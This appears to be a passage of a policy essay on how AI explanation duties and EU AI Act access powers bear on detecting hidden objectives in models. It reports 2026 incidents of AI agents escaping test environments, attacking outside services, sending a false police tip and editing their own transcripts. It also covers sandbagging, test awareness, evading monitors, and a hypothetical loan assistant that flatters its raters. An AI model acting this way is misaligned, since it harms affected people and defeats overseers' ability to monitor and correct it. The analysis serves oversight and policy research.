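A harmless-looking explanation could also lead a supervisor to look no further. There is good evidence that companies could produce such explanations by rigging the model or choosing the most convenient explanation method. But there is no documented case of a supervisor reading one and calling off a closer inspection. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people slightly less willing to recommend a faulty classifier, but those explanations came from researchers who had no stake in the result. I expect false assurance mainly where companies write their own explanations, as they usually do.

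The last worry is that examiners will settle for query access if that is enough to satisfy the rules. Casper and colleagues report that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading models had mostly examined inputs and outputs. They also cite Google's 2021 lobbying of the EU on a draft of the AI Act. Google claimed that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

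This is evidence that access was narrow and that at least one developer preferred it that way. But the developers volunteered for those audits and set the terms, rather than acting under a duty to explain decisions.

### How the duties could help

A duty to give true explanations gives an authority a reason to ask for better evidence. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, a customer's question about a refusal led the court's expert to ask for the formula behind the customer's score. In a simple scoring system, the formula is the internals. It is untested whether the same reasoning would lead a court or data protection authority to ask for a neural network's weights.

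Firms that have to explain decisions might also train people who later work on internals. The techniques overlap, as the success of relevance patching in *Pando* showed. But the law is harder to credit for these explanation techniques, because LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all appeared in 2016 and 2017, before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

The most practical benefit of explanation duties is documentation. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot) argues that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Companies commonly log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped a particular result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. To look for a hidden objective in the model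 that refused a loan in March, an examiner first has to find out which model it was. A bank that expects to have to explain the refusal has a reason to keep these records.

The best-documented obstacle to inspecting a model's internals is that its developer decides who may see them. A duty to explain loan decisions neither creates nor removes that obstacle.

### What the rules for the most capable models say

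The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and that other companies build products on. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks even if nobody has asked for an explanation of a decision.

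The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can demand information under Article 91. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a developer that fails to respond, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, faces a fine. Article 92 goes further and lets the Office evaluate a model itself. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows this in two situations: when the information from Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which one program sends queries to another.)

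"Further appropriate technical means" could cover almost anything, but the Commission spelled it out in July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include:

- the model's weights
- source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

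This is effectively white-box access, though it is not called that. The regulation's rules on access do not mention probes or steering, but an evaluator with everything on the list could use both.

Two further provisions matter for deception in particular. The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' actions. Otherwise, the developer could learn which internal signals the evaluators read and train its model against them, with the risk of evasion that FAR.AI found. The Commission must also consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

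Regulators with access to a model still need the skill to examine it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office recently appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. That is a start, but the auditing games suggest that even specialists with full access often miss what they are looking for.

#### What the AI Office has done so far

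The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received one.

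The summer's incidents then became the main subject. OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Office followed up in November, asking how the companies had changed their practices and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about monitoring is close to asking what a developer can still learn from a model's outputs.

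By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But every step in these accounts is a request for information, and none of them describes the Commission asking for a model's weights.

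The Office may lack the power to do so for the models that caused the trouble. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) traces the dispute to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The duties to evaluate models and report serious incidents apply to models on the market. A developer could therefore argue that an internal research model lies outside the rules even if it has attacked another company.

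This gap matters more than any preference for SHAP, because the best time to find a hidden objective is before release, when the Office's powers are least certain.

#### The Code of Practice and SB 53

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its work matches the Code on safety, security and transparency. To support monitoring after release, the Code's safety and security chapter commits developers to giving independent evaluators access to their most capable released model versions, those versions' chains of thought, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. This is more access than a bank's customer gets, and a version without safeguards may reveal behaviour that is hidden in the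 public version. But a chain of thought is text that the model generates, so this commitment does not extend to activations.

In an open letter described by Uuk, three policy organisations and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Bordt and colleagues' objection applies to AI developers as well as to banks, because a developer reporting on its model's internals chooses the autoencoder, the layer and the examples. White-box evidence from an interested party therefore deserves the same suspicion as a SHAP report from that party.

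California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law is unusual in treating deception by a model as its own category, but it does not prescribe how to detect it. A developer with poor detection methods will have fewer incidents to report, so the law gives it little incentive to improve them.

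Huxiu notes that SB 53 counts the computing power used to retrain a model, but that the main disclosure duties in such state laws still depend on deployment. Developers' assessments of the risks from internal use indirectly cover the stages before deployment.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on queries is too weak to rely on. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe, that their five criticisms are wrong or beside the point:

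| Criticism by Casper and colleagues | Reply by O'Neil |
|---|---|
| Auditors cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter | Auditors use all the historical data they can get and see how the system treated real people |
| Auditors cannot study components separately | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass statistical tests and still reason badly | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
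| Explanations from black-box methods are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| The results give little help with repairs | An auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil is largely right for the harms she has in mind, such as a health-care algorithm treating Black patients badly. If a lender's model refuses too many applicants from one group, the regulator can see this in its past decisions without knowing which neurons were responsible. Bordt and colleagues likewise prefer testing decisions to relying on explanations from a company with a stake in the result.

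Her method even has an advantage that Casper and colleagues overlook. A model may behave well because it detects a test, but past decisions were made in real use, so the records may contain evidence of any misbehaviour there. The records also go beyond black-box access, since permission to query a model does not entitle an auditor to the lender's files.

Historical data has two limits here. A new model has no history, and by the time it has one, the harm has happened. Even with perfect records, the auditor also has to know what to count. An auditor can easily compare approval rates between groups, but would find it much harder to count the times a chatbot misled someone who never found out.

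The two sides mostly discuss different audits. Casper and colleagues consider audits that also cover hidden flaws that appear only on unusual inputs, and they cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding them. They add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. O'Neil gives no reason to think that historical data would solve this problem for a model that has not yet been released.

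Developers sometimes object that white-box access would let outsiders steal their models. In response, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. The auditor sends a program to the developer's computers and receives the results. This would be enough for probes, steering and circuit analysis, which weakens the argument that queries are the only safe option.

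### Should regulators insist on internals?

Some critics worry instead that regulators and researchers will ask for too much understanding. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that evidence about internals can make deployment safer, but calls it a fallacy to make such evidence the deciding condition for deployment. It points out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, and that society relies instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

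They propose to authorise particular uses of a model and not the model itself, because ability varies so much between similar tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Each use would have to satisfy six conditions:

1. Its real use stays within the purpose that someone authorised.
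2. There is a reliable way to check its outputs.
3. Someone monitors it for failures after release.
4. A named organisation is responsible for it.
5. The people it affects can get reasons and appeal.
6. There are agreed triggers for restricting or withdrawing it.

Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the overall result is the lowest score:

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d)=\min_i v_i(d)$$

where *d* is the use and *v*ᵢ its score on condition *i*. Suppose a bank's loan assistant meets the first five conditions, but nobody has decided what would make the bank switch it off. Its average is 0.83 and its overall result is 0, so the bank may not use it. This is a good rule for loans. An average would let a bank make up for a missing appeals process with excellent monitoring, which is no help to the person who wants to appeal.

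The proposal is less convincing when a model may have hidden objectives. A model could have one and still meet all six conditions if its bad behaviour was rare or hard to recognise. The comparison with surgeons is reassuring partly because people already know a lot about what surgeons want, and because one surgeon with a concealed motive can't work in thousands of hospitals at once, as a model could. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models recognise tests and sometimes underperform on purpose, and they propose using many independent evaluators with different methods. That helps only if some of those methods do not depend on the model's cooperation, and reading its activations is an obvious candidate.

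They also cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal representations and how well its outputs reflected them. They reasonably conclude that understanding a model does not by itself fix it. The gap also gives auditors a reason to inspect the internals, because the model represented hazards that its outputs omitted.

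An essay in AI Frontiers criticises the research itself. It compares neural networks to the weather and to living things, which scientists do not try to explain one molecule at a time. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte, so the explanation must leave almost everything out. It will omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The lending model with the rare trigger showed why this objection is serious.

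The essay cites a decade of disappointing results. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The essay concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". It appeared in May 2025, before Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That experiment makes the verdict look too harsh, although it needed features and steering, not a complete account of the model.

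The essay instead recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them, which also requires white-box access. A regulator who fully agreed with the essay would have a reason to fund different research, but no reason to accept explanations based only on inputs and outputs.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues in legal terms that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not reduce people's ability to examine AI systems. It begins with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, and a false tip that Anthropic agents sent to a real police department. Winter advised the AI Office on the legal side of the Code of Practice, according to LawAI, the institute he directs.

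Their concern is a problem for a system that authorises uses by checking outcomes. Monitoring, liability and withdrawal all begin with someone noticing that something went wrong and working out who or what was responsible. Those steps become more difficult if models become harder to follow.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how far practice is from any of these ideals. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published reports. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small, successful edits in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report does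 not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

This is probably the most important recent case of AI agents misbehaving in secret, and as far as the reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals. Duties to explain loan decisions were not the reason. Henry suggests that one cause was the immaturity of the tools, and quotes DeepMind's interpretability team as saying in December 2025 that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The other cause was that the investigators lacked access. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. It would have been worth switching on such monitoring before trying to inspect internals, which takes more resources.

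### One loan assistant, two sets of rules

Suppose an Austrian bank buys a loan assistant from a software vendor, which built it on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. The assistant reads each application, writes a summary and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer nearly always follows the recommendation.

Suppose also that the model learned in training to seek high ratings from whoever judges its answers, and does not disclose this. Loan officers rate the summaries and prefer ones that agree with them. The assistant plays down a missed payment if the officer has noted "good customer, hope we can do this", but dwells on the applicant's debts if the note says "not sure about this one".

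A bank refuses a loan to an applicant whose loan officer had doubts about her, and she asks why. The bank reruns her application with different figures and replies that she would have got the loan if her monthly debt payments had been €600 instead of €900. This explanation is true, tells her what to change, and may well be enough under the GDPR. But it doesn't reveal that another applicant with the same debts got a loan because his officer was friendlier.

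| Who | What they must explain | What they can examine | Could they find the hidden objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its decision and the assistant's role, to the applicant | Applications, officers' notes, the assistant's answers | Yes, if it thinks to vary the notes |
| Vendor | The system's design and limits, to authorities and the bank, from December 2027 | Its own software, and the model through queries | Yes, in the same way |
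| Developer | The model's properties, to the AI Office and to companies that build on it | Weights, activations and training data | Perhaps, but it has no loan files |
| Data protection authority | Nothing; it checks the bank's explanation | Whatever the bank holds, including trade secrets | Only from the bank's records |
| AI Office | Nothing; it supervises the developer | Potentially everything the developer has | Perhaps, if it has grounds to evaluate the model |

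The bank can run the easiest test, which is to process real applications twice, once with an encouraging note and once with a discouraging one. If the note changes the recommendation in 3% of applications, 100 pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one change. Since a language model's answers can vary even when the input is the same, the bank should also run pairs with identical notes and compare how often the recommendation changes. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but somebody has to suspect that the notes affect the recommendation.

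Another duty might prompt the suspicion. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems, including lenders that assess people's creditworthiness, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using such a system. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template until January 2027. Lenders that did the assessment thoughtfully would ask whether two similar applicants could get different answers for reasons unrelated to their finances, but lenders in a hurry would just attach the vendor's SHAP chart.

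The developer, by contrast, could search the model's activations for signs that it is inferring what its reader wants to hear, but might find them without knowing how they affect loans in Austria. The developer's duties concern systemic risk, and a few unfair refusals at one bank would hardly qualify. A model pursuing the same objective in thousands of banks, hospitals and government offices might qualify, but each institution would see only its own cases. Under SB 53, this behaviour would not be an incident, because the model is misleading loan officers rather than evading its developer's controls.

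If the bank found the effect and passed it on, this could lead to an inspection of the model's internals. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. Here the downstream provider is the vendor, so unless the bank had built the assistant itself, it would have to persuade the vendor to report a fault in the vendor's own product. If the vendor did, the Office could ask the developer for an explanation and, if the answer was inadequate, for the weights. Evaluators could then run the bank's paired applications, find what differs inside the model between the two notes, suppress it, and see whether the recommendations stop changing.
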